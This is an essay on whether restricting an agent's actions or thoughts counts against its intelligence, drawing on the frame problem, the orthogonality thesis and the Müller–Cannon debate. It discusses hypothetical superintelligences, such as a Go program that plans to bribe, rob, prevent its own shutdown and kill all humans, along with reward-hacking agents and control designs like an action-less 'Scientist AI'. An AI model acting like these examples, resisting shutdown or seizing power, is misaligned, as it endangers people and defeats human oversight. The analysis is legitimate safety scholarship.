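# Whether restricting an agent's options undermines the claim that it is intelligent

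## What it means to restrict an agent, and what intelligence is taken to be

In philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is something that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach goals. People, chess programs, robots and some systems built on language models are agents. Every agent has limits. Some come from outside, as when someone locks a door or a developer gives a program no way to send email. Others come from the agent itself, which may not think of something it could do or may refuse to do it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such limits count against calling an agent intelligent. The question matters to developers, who deliberately restrict AI systems, often for safety, and want to know whether making a system safer must also make it less intelligent.

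### Four ways to miss an option

Suppose a woman comes home at four and finds she has left her keys inside. She sits on the front step to wait for her husband, who gets back at six. At least four things could be keeping her there.

An *available action* is something an agent could do if it chose to, whether or not it thinks of doing so. Climbing in through an upstairs bedroom window is not available to someone without a ladder, even if the window is open.

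Or the kitchen window at the back is unlatched. She opened it herself that morning and could be indoors within a minute, but she does not think of it. Climbing through the window is available to her but never becomes a *considered option*, an action she represents to herself as something she might do.

Or she has thought of breaking the glass in the front door but decided against it because she would rather lose two hours than pay for a new pane. Breaking the glass is then a *ruled-out option*, one that an agent thinks of, or could think of, but will not choose.

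Or she has left a pan on a lit stove. If she thought of this, she would reach for the stone at once. She has the action she needs and has even considered it, but she lacks the *scenario* (a way the world might be or turn out) in which it would be worth taking.

A neighbour across the road sees a woman on a step in every case, but the cases suggest different conclusions about her mind. The missing ladder is no evidence about her mind. Leaving the glass alone is, if anything, a sign of good sense. Forgetting the window looks like a lapse, though one everybody has. The stakes are far higher with the pan, but the mental slip may be no bigger than forgetting the window.

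The boundaries between these conditions are not sharp. Someone who has refused to climb through windows for long enough may stop thinking of windows at all. An outsider can also deliberately cause any of these conditions. For example, a developer can take a tool away from a program, train it to refuse certain requests, or leave a subject out of its training data so that options and scenarios involving that subject never come up.

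### Three accounts of intelligence

Whether any of this reflects on the woman's intelligence depends on what the word means, and no definition is generally accepted. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than 70, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they acknowledge that it is hard to argue that any one of them is objectively the correct definition, though some are clearer and more general than others.

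Their own definition draws on what most of the others share, which is that they treat intelligence as a property of an individual dealing with an environment, connect it with success at some goal, and assume that the environment will hold surprises. They combine these features into the definition "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In *Universal Intelligence*, the longer paper that also states the idea mathematically, Legg and Hutter (2007) add that they take intelligence to be the effect of capacities such as planning and reasoning, whichever capacities those happen to be. An agent may lack a faculty that humans have and make up for it with one that humans lack. On this account, a missing option matters only to the extent that it reduces the agent's success over many goals and situations, and the two hours the woman lost by forgetting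 the kitchen window were a loss on one afternoon.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. An agent can have a great deal of this *instrumental intelligence* and still want very odd things. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who plans his life with ordinary care but is wholly indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit calls this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and says only that the man need not be unintelligent, since he may plan impeccably for what he does care about. The same is true of someone who rules out breaking a window for a reason that everyone else finds silly.

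*General intelligence* is a broader notion, meaning cognitive ability across nearly all the domains in which humans have it. Bostrom draws on it in his later book on superintelligence, which he defines as outperforming humans in every intelligent capability they have. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a review of the book, criticizes it for never defining intelligence itself. Restricting an agent is more likely to make it fail a standard based on breadth, because a gap in even one domain counts against it. It is unclear how large the gap must be. Bostrom remarked in 2012 that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in choosing means in every domain. Some authors also count reflection on one's own goals as part of general intelligence, but Bostrom's sense of intelligence does not require it.

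François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge and the amount of practice it got. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks neither could have known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Skill is only the output of this process, and a system with unlimited practice or built-in knowledge can score high on any number of tasks with hardly any intelligence. By this definition, whether the woman on the step checks the back of the house next time would matter more than the window she missed.

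Chollet does not present this as the only correct definition. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the broad everyday notion reduces to it, but accepts that learning efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence. Chollet's formal set-up bears directly on restriction because it fixes in advance the set of responses that any program may give, which he compares to the motor space of an animal or a robot. No system loses marks for failing to take an action outside that set.

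### Capacity and performance

What an agent is able to do (its *capacity*) can differ from what it does under particular conditions (its *performance*). Designers of intelligence tests encountered this difference early. Legg and Hutter recount that the psychologist David Wechsler thought Alfred Binet's original tests relied too heavily on verbal skill, which put some otherwise intelligent people at a disadvantage, including deaf people and those taking the test in a second language. He therefore mixed verbal and non-verbal problems. Poor eyesight can also make a written test misleading. The problem is worse with animals. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses, so an experimenter who uses only visual tests will underestimate them.

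Chollet's formalism allows for the same gap. He defines skill as the average score that one finished program gets on a task, and the system's potential on that task as the skill of the best program it could have produced after ideal training. A poorly taught system may show little of its potential.

In the testing cases, somebody has a reason apart from the low score to think that the capacity is higher. The deaf child, for example, does well on the non-verbal problems. Without such evidence, one could use the distinction to excuse any failure by saying that the ability was there and the circumstances hid it. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without having any goal to use its intelligence on, but they answer that its intelligence would then be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

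The missing ladder passes this kind of check easily, since the woman climbs in as soon as someone lends her one. The kitchen window is harder to classify. A small hint ("did you try the back?") would have been enough, so in one sense she was able to think of it. But she had no hint, and finding the option unaided is a good part of what people mean by being clever. None of the definitions above settles how much help an agent can get before its success stops being its own.

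### Two starting positions

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, holds that limiting an agent's capabilities tells against its claim to general intelligence, though he gets there by way of another subject, which is whether anyone could prove that a general AI will behave well. He models an agent as a rule that takes the whole history of its perceptions and actions so far and returns the next action. A standard of good behaviour is then a set of permitted histories. He shows that no automatic procedure can decide, for every agent of this kind, whether it will always keep within the set. (One can still prove it for particular agents. An agent that never does anything is an easy case.)

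Because proof is so hard to obtain, a developer might prefer to limit the agent's capabilities. Jilk replies that this is an option but "probably begs the question", because an agent with impoverished intelligence is much less likely to be *generally* intelligent. In his view, general AI must be able to operate in any environment, and a weakened system will presumably fail in some of them.

The reply's step from limited capabilities to an impoverished intelligence is too quick, because the first doesn't necessarily imply the second. Jilk's own paper, for example, describes a filter, which he calls a deontological governor, between the agent's program and its motors. The filter compares each proposed action with the rules and substitutes a permitted action if the proposed one breaks them. This works only if the rules always leave at least one action permitted. The program can change and learn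 while the filter stays the same. The agent loses some actions, but its reasoning need not be any worse. Jilk also concedes that somebody might find a workable set of rules that does not push the agent's capabilities below the level of general intelligence. His claim is therefore about what is likely, and it is most convincing when the restriction applies to the agent's thinking.

The opposite starting point is that intelligence and freedom of action are separate quantities. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and to use it, by reasoning and inference. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system, and hence its power to bring about outcomes. Goal-directedness is preferring one outcome to another when nothing in the evidence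 favours either. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program trained only to classify pictures as accurately as the data allow has no such preference, though it would acquire one if its makers arbitrarily gave one class double weight.

Their argument for separating intelligence from affordances rests on a medical example. In their description, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, has zero affordances and may still be very intelligent. "Zero" is an idealisation, since many such patients can still communicate by moving their eyes. But this somewhat strengthens the example, because the intelligence patients show once they can communicate was plainly there before.

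On this basis, Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would predict without acting. One part generates theories that could explain the observed data. The other takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaging over the theories weighted by how well each fits the data and how simple it is. Because the system is designed to give the single correct probability for each question, it would have no leeway to choose an answer for its effect on people. It would have very few affordances and no goals, but its designers want it to be capable enough to speed up research and check the actions that other AI systems propose.

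They have not shown that a powerful system of this kind can be built, and they say that the inference methods it depends on are untested at the scale of the largest current models. Their discussion of misuse supports the conceptual point better than their design does. A user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what one should do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. The user would supply the goal and the actions, but the intelligence would come from the system, which would not need to be made any more intelligent.

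The separation does not cover every restriction. Bengio and colleagues write that a more intelligent agent has, in a sense, "a wider array of possible thoughts". If so, a system to which fewer options occur is to that extent less intelligent, even by their own account. They also treat narrowing a system's intelligence, for instance by training it on limited data for one task, as a separate safety measure from limiting its actions. Their view and Jilk's are therefore less opposed than they first appear. Jilk's argument hardly applies to a restriction that only removes an affordance, such as a locked door, but both sides could count an agent's inability to think of certain options as a loss of intelligence.

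### Why every agent leaves most options unexamined

An agent with no limits on its thought would be hopeless, so it is too simple to say that limits on action are harmless to intelligence and limits on thought are not.

Philosophers and AI researchers call this difficulty the frame problem. A *frame* here is the set of considerations an agent treats as relevant to a problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a system can, without magic, think and act with a sense of what is relevant in its context. The name comes from a narrower problem that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found in early AI programs, which used formal logic to work out what an action would change. Such a program also needed axioms for everything the action would *not* change. It needed one axiom for the fact that a blue block stays blue when moved, another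 for the fact that it stays blue when picked up, and so on for every property and every kind of action, until the list became unmanageable.

The best-known illustration of the wider problem is a story about three robots in *Cognitive Wheels* (Dennett, 1984). The designers tell the first robot, R1, that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is also on the wagon. R1 had stored that fact but did not infer that the bomb would come out with the battery.

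Its successor, R1D1, therefore has to deduce the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the same wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off while it is still proving something about how many times the wheels will turn. The designers then build R2D1, which labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off again while R2D1 sits outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore.

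R1 considers too little, while R1D1 fails because it tries to work out everything that might be relevant. R2D1 tries to sort everything first, which doesn't solve the problem because sorting also requires considering everything. Dennett writes that a designer needs a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and picks out the part it uses without first going through the rest. He adds that a creature able to solve any problem given a million years is not intelligent. The reviewer in *machine learning futures 6* prefers to define intelligence as the use of information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a task. Under that definition, R1D1's extra deductions count against its intelligence.

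Considering more options can make a reasoner look foolish. Dennett retells a story of McCarthy's about the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat. Someone hears the puzzle and suggests walking upstream to a bridge. Told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. McCarthy calls him a dunce, though an inventive one. He considers more options than a normal solver but misses what the problem is.

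The same holds for scenarios. Dennett (2024), in *Cesta k inteligencii*, the Slovak version of a talk he gave in 1984, argues that any finite being that must decide in time has to be built from the start to ignore most of the information it could have. It treats some features of the world as fixed, without checking them, and does not register others at all. An insect-eating bird follows single insects through the air, while an anteater takes in ants by the batch and never tracks one. Nobody decides to assume that most moving things have rigid parts, but human vision relies on that assumption, which makes it fast. A creature like this does not weigh and dismiss the scenarios in which its assumptions fail, because they never occur to it.

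The blog post *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) reports that the cognitive scientists Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars doubt that anyone has shown the frame problem to be insoluble. They argue that if the only difficulty is that a system has very many propositions to search, there are better ways to search than one item at a time. The post objects that the propositions are infinite in number, not just numerous. Who is right hardly matters for the present question, because a better search method is better because it skips most of the items, so even an agent with a complete solution would not examine most of its options.

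Dennett observes that even very intelligent people overlook large flaws in their plans that seem obvious afterwards. If an agent had to examine every option to count as intelligent, nobody would qualify. Some omissions still count against an agent, however. Dennett distinguishes stupidity from ignorance, and one of his examples of stupidity is a man who locks his keys in the car and then spends an hour wondering how to get his family out of it. The man has all the knowledge he needs but fails to use it, which is a worse failing than lacking that knowledge.

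So knowing that an agent is restricted doesn't settle whether it is intelligent. We have to ask how it would respond if its circumstances changed. Dennett suggests a test of this kind. He makes himself a midnight snack by routine, hardly thinking, but he would have acted differently if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned or the plate was dirty, and this shows that he is not an automaton. He contrasts this with the *Sphex* wasp, which keeps repeating its inspection of its burrow until it is exhausted. We could test the woman on the step in the same way, by calling across the road that there is smoke in her kitchen and seeing whether she picks up the stone.

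## A Go-playing superintelligence that cannot question its goal

When a woman on her doorstep hears someone shout that there is smoke in her kitchen, her response shows whether she can use new information to get something she already wants, which is for her house not to burn. That test isn't enough for people who count reflection on goals as part of general intelligence. They think an agent that can't ask whether its goal is worth having lacks part of that intelligence, however resourceful it is otherwise.

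In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) imagine a program that plays Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory with stones. The program can plan to kill all humans in order to win, but it cannot think that killing them would be bad. Müller and Cannon doubt that any single notion of intelligence fits such a program, and they argue that a well-known case for fearing advanced AI requires such a notion.

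### One word in two premises

The conclusion of that case is that superintelligent AI poses an *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction. Müller and Cannon reconstruct the case from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. If both are true, a superintelligent AI that people cannot control may have goals that are incompatible with human survival.

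The premise about goals is the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom stated in 2012. It concerns *final goals*, which an agent pursues for their own sake, as opposed to *instrumental goals*, which it pursues because they help with something else. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at more or less every point, so an agent could be brilliant and want nothing except paperclips. The "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years each time it checked what they were. He claims that a highly intelligent agent could have nearly any other goal. This doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely, only that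 such agents are possible.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each. The claim that a superintelligence would escape control is about general intelligence, while the claim that intelligence can be combined with any goal (the orthogonality thesis) is only about instrumental intelligence. This shift in meaning makes the argument invalid, even if each premise is true in its own sense. Treating instrumental intelligence as one component of general intelligence doesn't help, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for that component.

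Müller and Cannon therefore try to keep to instrumental intelligence throughout. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, already outplays people but threatens nobody, because it doesn't interact with anything beyond the board. A dangerous program would have to act beyond the board. They discuss a scenario from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in which a computer's goal is to maximise its chess performance. It works out that it would do better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. It might then study its opponents' psychology, and eventually conclude that killing all humans is the safest course. To reach that conclusion, the computer has to widen its frame from chess moves to the world in which people play chess. Once it can do this, they say, its intelligence is so wide that it looks general.

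They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier receives an order and looks for good ways to carry it out and stay alive. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, because events on the battlefield change what matters, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An adult playing chess with a small child has the same flexibility. He may let the child win because he sees that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, or he may leave the board because something more important has come up.

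These examples support less than Müller and Cannon need. The general keeps changing her frame, but she does it to win the war, and she never asks whether the war is worth winning. A single-minded agent could have all the skill the example describes. The adult at the chessboard supports their claim better, since he gives up winning for something more worthwhile. But he presumably cared about the child's enjoyment before the game began, and another parent could step back in the same way and decide that the child needs to learn how to lose.

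### The fourteen thoughts

Müller and Cannon's program, AlphaGo+++, is a massively improved AlphaGo that maximises expected utility. It scores each possible outcome by how well that outcome serves the goal, weights the scores by probability and picks the action with the highest total.

They list four thoughts that the argument for existential risk requires such a program to have. It can win by bribing its human opponent, so it will rob a bank to get the money. It cannot win if someone turns it off. The more it dominates the world, the better its chances. And it should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances of winning.

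The Go-playing superintelligence is supposed to be unable to think ten other thoughts. These include that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that it is responsible for its actions, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it if nothing else is at stake, and that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. It also can't think that some things are more important than its winning at Go, or that some goals are better than others.

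Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can realise what is relevant to its goal would not also realise that reflecting on the goal is relevant. They write that the line between the two "seems to be arbitrary."

Of the ten thoughts listed, only the moral ones seem to have no bearing on the game. The thought that world domination would involve suppressing people, and may imply suffering, is largely a prediction. A program that plans to dominate the world needs that prediction, since people who suffer tend to fight back. The thought that stabbing a human hurts, and should therefore be avoided, combines a medical fact with advice. Even the preference for consistent goals over inconsistent ones could be useful to an agent that cares only about Go, because inconsistent goals would get in its way.

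The four thoughts on the accessible side are also open to dispute. They assume, as Omohundro and Bostrom both argue, that agents with very different final goals will share instrumental goals such as surviving and acquiring resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds that nobody has yet given a satisfactory general formalisation of this claim for the pursuit of power. A Go program might therefore never think of world domination, for reasons unrelated to ethics, and the puzzle about the line would then not arise.

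### Asking a question and accepting the answer

"Inaccessible" could mean that the program cannot consider a thought at all, or that it can consider it but will not come to agree with it. The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, bases much of his reply on this ambiguity. A proposition is *weakly accessible* to an agent if the agent can think about whether it is true, and *strongly accessible* if the agent can also conclude that it is true.

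He argues that all ten thoughts must be weakly accessible to AlphaGo+++, because a superintelligence by definition has every meaningful cognitive ability that people have, and people can wonder whether promises matter.

Strong accessibility, by contrast, can decrease as an agent gets smarter. Häggström's example is the proposition that the moon is made of green cheese. A smarter agent is less able to reach this conclusion, since part of being intelligent is not believing false things. So if AlphaGo+++ never concludes that killing all humans has negative utility, the reason may be that the proposition is false. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, he says, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If everything else is equal, including the number of wins, killing all humans has a utility of exactly zero. The proposition is then false, and the program doesn't believe it because it has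 understood the matter correctly.

This depends heavily on what "utility" means. In an online discussion after the paper came out, one of its authors said they had used the word, at least in the last item on their list, in Jeremy Bentham's sense of pleasure and the absence of pain. In that sense, the proposition is a fact about how much pleasure and pain there would be, and AlphaGo+++ could know it as well as anyone. Häggström, who also considers this reading, thinks the program would probably work out that killing everyone reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering, but would carry on because it cares about Go. On either reading, the proposition gives the program no reason to stop.

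He also considers four ways an intelligent agent might be stuck with its goal. Müller and Cannon had mentioned all four and dismissed them together, arguing that people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Häggström rejects the possibility that a superintelligence could be unable to reflect on its goals, again by definition. He also rejects the possibility that it could revise its goals and then fail to act on the new ones, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to bring about.

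An agent might also be able to reflect on its goals but not do so. Häggström is confident that a superintelligence would think hard about its instrumental goals, since choosing good ones is a hallmark of intelligence, but he is much less sure that it would reflect on its final goals. People find it useful to step back from their lives now and then, and they seem to do this more than other animals, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do it even more. He calls this wild extrapolation and says that whether a superintelligence would reflect this way may depend on how its designers build it.

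His main argument addresses the remaining possibility, that the agent reflects but never changes its mind. In his example, an AI whose goal is to maximise paperclip production begins to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two, and because it has not yet switched goals, its only standard is how many paperclips will result. It therefore makes whichever choice will lead to more paperclips, which is nearly always to keep the goal it has.

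There are exceptions, such as a case Häggström imagines in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser works out that obeying yields more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal. It could have changed its goal all along but had no reason to until then.

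The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser could not look beyond its narrow goal and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admits that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, part of what he is defending. The answer would fail if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and if learning them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that all of this is true but doesn't claim to have refuted it.

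### Considering a thought without being moved by it

The philosopher Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, raises a simpler objection, that the orthogonality thesis is about intelligence and final goals, not intelligence and moral reasoning. Intelligence and moral reasoning may well go together, but a superintelligence might give the best available answers about what one ought to do, write excellent ethics papers, and still want only paperclips. In that case, getting better at moral reasoning would not change what it wants.

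Müller and Cannon read the thesis differently. They write in their paper that it "denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals". In the online discussion, one of them asked readers to agree only that a world with much pleasure and little pain is worth *considering* as the better one, and added that, on their interpretation, an agent to which the thesis applies cannot consider this. A reader replied that agents can consider any proposition and that the thesis implies only that they need not be moved by it.

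Bostrom's wording supports the reader, because it pairs levels of intelligence with goals and doesn't cover beliefs or trains of thought. Müller and Cannon discuss an agent that knows its goal is wrong but lacks the motivation to change it. They treat this as an extra assumption that could be added to repair the argument, and they think anyone who added it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. Dung thinks this is exactly the kind of agent the thesis allows for.

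Another reader tried to show what it would be like to be AlphaGo+++. Suppose you are certain that kidnappers have locked up everyone on Earth and put you in a simulation full of unconscious puppets. If White wins a particular game of Go, everybody goes free. If Black wins, the kidnappers will torture everyone for ever. You would bribe Black's player, make sure that nobody could switch you off, and take over the simulated world if that helped. You would understand the suggestion that superior play is more honourable, but it wouldn't matter to you. The example shows that someone of ordinary intelligence could accept the four thoughts and be unmoved by most of the ten without any loss of understanding. It doesn't show that a mind could care about Go for its own sake, because the person in it cares about the prisoners.

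Some philosophers deny that an agent can understand morality without being motivated by it. According to strong *moral internalism*, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has a reason, or is motivated, to do it. If there are also knowable moral truths, a superintelligence would know them and so would have a reason, or be motivated, to act on them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

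Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists agree that a professor of ethics could argue brilliantly and feel no inclination to behave well. They say she only uses the words, and doesn't sincerely judge that she ought to do anything. By the same reasoning, a machine could declare killing wrong and still kill everyone by turning them into paperclips, because its declaration would not be a genuine moral judgement.

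That answers the worry about danger, but it complicates the question of intelligence. If strong internalism is true, the machine cannot sincerely judge that it ought not to kill. Dung says the reason has nothing to do with its intelligence, which is convincing if the machine lacks only the motivation. But he also mentions a version of internalism on which such agents lack real competence with moral words. His claim is less convincing on that version, because not grasping a concept sounds like a failure to understand something.

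### Whether people revise their final goals

Müller and Cannon say that a person brought up to count grains of sand or maximise paperclips could think it over and choose to live differently. They argue that if people can do this, a mind that far exceeds a human one should be able to as well.

Readers replied that people also keep fixed goals. Andrew Wiles, for example, spent years trying to prove Fermat's last theorem. An American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist could both become much cleverer without changing sides, since each owes the loyalty to history rather than to reasoning. Armstrong makes a similar point about scientists, whose ethics have ranged from Darwin's humanitarianism to Newton's vindictiveness and the bombings of the mathematician Ted Kaczynski. These examples make it hard to believe that intelligence reliably leads people to the same goals, though they don't show that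 it has no effect on goals.

Other readers denied that people revise their final goals. On their view, people discover that something they wanted no longer serves their final goal, and mistake this for a change in the goal itself. A man who wants chocolate changes his mind after reading the label, but only because he wanted to be thin more. A child raised to make paperclips who stops when she leaves home may have wanted her parents' approval all along. Dung similarly suggests that humans' final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. He adds that even if people do revise their final goals, AI systems may differ from humans in this respect.

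This view is too easy to defend, because whenever someone appears to change a final goal, one can suppose a deeper goal that stayed the same, as Häggström did when Lindenfors questioned him. Biological drives don't firmly support the view either, since hunger strikers sometimes starve themselves to death for a cause. They may never stop wanting food, but that desire plainly does not finally govern their conduct. In the discussion, one of the paper's authors conceded that they had no theory of how goals relate to each other, and that perhaps some goal has to stay in place for an agent to judge anything. Häggström wonders whether people have final goals at all. He suggests that the search for meaning in life reflects confusion about what we want, in which case our flexibility would not be a sign of greater intelligence.

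The question about intelligence can be addressed without settling this dispute. If people have fixed final goals, then having one cannot disqualify AlphaGo+++ as intelligent without disqualifying them too. If people sometimes revise their final goals, then an intelligent agent can do so, but it takes a further argument to show that an agent that never does is less intelligent, and human examples alone can't supply that argument.

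### Ruled out, overlooked or unthinkable

Suppose first that AlphaGo+++ can think the ten thoughts but rules them out. Müller and Cannon are right that a program must be able to widen its frame to be a danger to humanity, and probably right that a program with this ability can also reflect on its goal. Their mistake is to expect that reflection to weaken its commitment to the goal. The program judges the alternatives by the goal it already has, so it rejects them. The line between the two lists is then no longer arbitrary, because it separates the thoughts that help to win at Go from the ones that don't. The same notion of intelligence can serve in both premises, so the argument for existential risk is valid again. It may still be unsound. One problem is that its premise about control is stronger than it needs to be, since, as a reader pointed out, most people who worry about AI think only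 that it *could* escape human control.

The restriction here gives us no reason to call the program unintelligent. The program is like the woman on the step who thinks of breaking the glass and decides against it, though it has monstrous priorities instead of her sensible ones.

If the program cannot think the ten thoughts at all, much more of Müller and Cannon's point holds. Ethical reasoning is one of the domains in which humans have cognitive ability, so a program with no capacity for it is not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. Its planning would probably suffer too. Müller and Cannon mention a concern that extreme instrumental skill may require understanding other agents, including their ethical reflections. To bribe an opponent, for example, the program needs to know that some players would think it dishonourable to accept and might call the police. It could perhaps represent what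 other people find honourable while being unable to ask the same question about its own conduct. But that gap would be strange. The charge of arbitrariness is a good one here, because someone would have to explain how a mind could understand everyone else's reasons for changing their goals but be unable to apply the idea to itself.

AIXI is the closest example. It is a mathematical description of an agent that, with unlimited computing power, would collect as much of the reward its designers specify as any agent could. One reader offered a version of it as a counterexample to Müller and Cannon, since it would be enormously capable and its goal would never change. Another answered that AIXI does not reason about its goal at all, so it cannot show that an agent could reason about its goal and still keep it. Müller and Cannon note that such systems have no room for revising their reward. AIXI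 therefore shows that extreme instrumental intelligence is compatible with never questioning a goal, at least in theory. Whether it is also generally intelligent depends on whether the definition includes reflecting on goals, which was the original point of disagreement.

Even a list of thoughts the program cannot have would not make it harmless. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, by outperforming people in a few strategically important domains. Müller and Cannon themselves end by warning that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage. So a gap in the program's ethical thinking could count against its general intelligence without making people much safer.

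In a third case, the program could think the ten thoughts but doesn't. A reader described an agent that is superhuman in every domain and has no particular interest in ethics. It destroys all life, spends thirty million years proving theorems about Go and only then notices that Go doesn't matter. Armstrong describes a system that could be in the same position, although he uses it to defend the orthogonality thesis. He imagines connecting an *oracle*, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of decisions, to a human-level AI with some arbitrary goal. The second AI queries the oracle for the action that would best achieve its goal, then carries it out. Together they make a superintelligent system with that goal. Even if the oracle knows everything about ethics, the second AI doesn't query it on that subject.

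It would help to give such an agent a test like Dennett's, by asking it whether Go is worth playing and seeing what it does. If it can discuss the question intelligently, it had the capacity but was not using it, much like the woman who needed only a hint about the kitchen window. If it then carries on as before, the thought has now been ruled out. If it can make nothing of the question, it lacks the capacity.

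### Whether a simple goal would last

Since Armstrong wrote, the argument has partly moved from which minds are possible to which are likely. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* describes the argument from possibility as establishing only a very weak thesis, that many combinations of intelligence and motivation are logically and physically possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is similarly cautious, restating orthogonality as the claim that great skill at means-end reasoning doesn't *guarantee* any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power.

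*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved in creatures that had to survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and its intelligence has values built into it. This is a reasonable account of animals, but it is harder to extend to machines, because developers choose what to train them for. Dung observes that in standard reinforcement learning, a developer specifies a reward and trains the system to collect it. Some programs have learned to circle endlessly in a video game because circling earned points. Dung leaves open whether training on any reward at all could produce the abilities needed for a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If not, a very capable system would have a narrower range of possible goals than the orthogonality thesis suggests, though those goals would not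 necessarily be good.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts that intelligence takes a goal as given and assigns the questioning of goals to a separate property, wisdom. On this view, an agent that never asks whether its goal deserves the effort lacks wisdom, but its intelligence is unimpaired. This makes the dispute partly about labels, because Müller and Cannon could reply that what they call general intelligence includes wisdom. The separate label is still useful because it lets someone call AlphaGo+++ seriously deficient without denying that it could outthink everyone.

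The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* is closer to Müller and Cannon's original suspicion. It accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that very strange minds are possible, but argues that we should not expect a reflective, self-improving intelligence to stay bound to a nearly meaningless "terminal goal" it happened to pick up in training.

Häggström's argument about the paperclip maximiser does not fully answer this. It works if the agent has a definite goal against which it can measure every alternative, but a goal that emerged by accident in training might not be definite enough. Suppose a system acquires the goal of making "paperclips", but nothing settles whether bent ones, plastic ones or pictures of them count. As it learns more, it has to decide what counts as a paperclip, and the goal cannot fully determine that decision. Its goal could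 then shift through reflection, perhaps to include plastic paperclips, without the system ever rejecting paperclips. Nothing in this process would push it towards kindness in particular.

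## A formal measure applied to an agent that has lost an action

Whether a mind can question its goal matters less when somebody else sets the goal. In the mathematical version of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the environment supplies the goal as a stream of rewards, and the agent aims only to collect as much reward as it can. We can therefore take an action away from an agent and calculate how far its score could fall. Researchers still use this score as a reference point. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) bases its rough account of general AI and superintelligence on it.

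### How the score works

The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action from a fixed list. In Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game, for example, the agent's possible actions are to guess that 0, 1 or 2 of two tossed coins will land heads. It then observes how the coins landed, and gets a dollar if it was right and nothing if it was wrong.

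The agent's score over all environments is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly its *policy*, the rule that fixes how likely it is to choose each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, the rule that fixes how likely each observation and reward is after any such history.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
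- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost always has high complexity.
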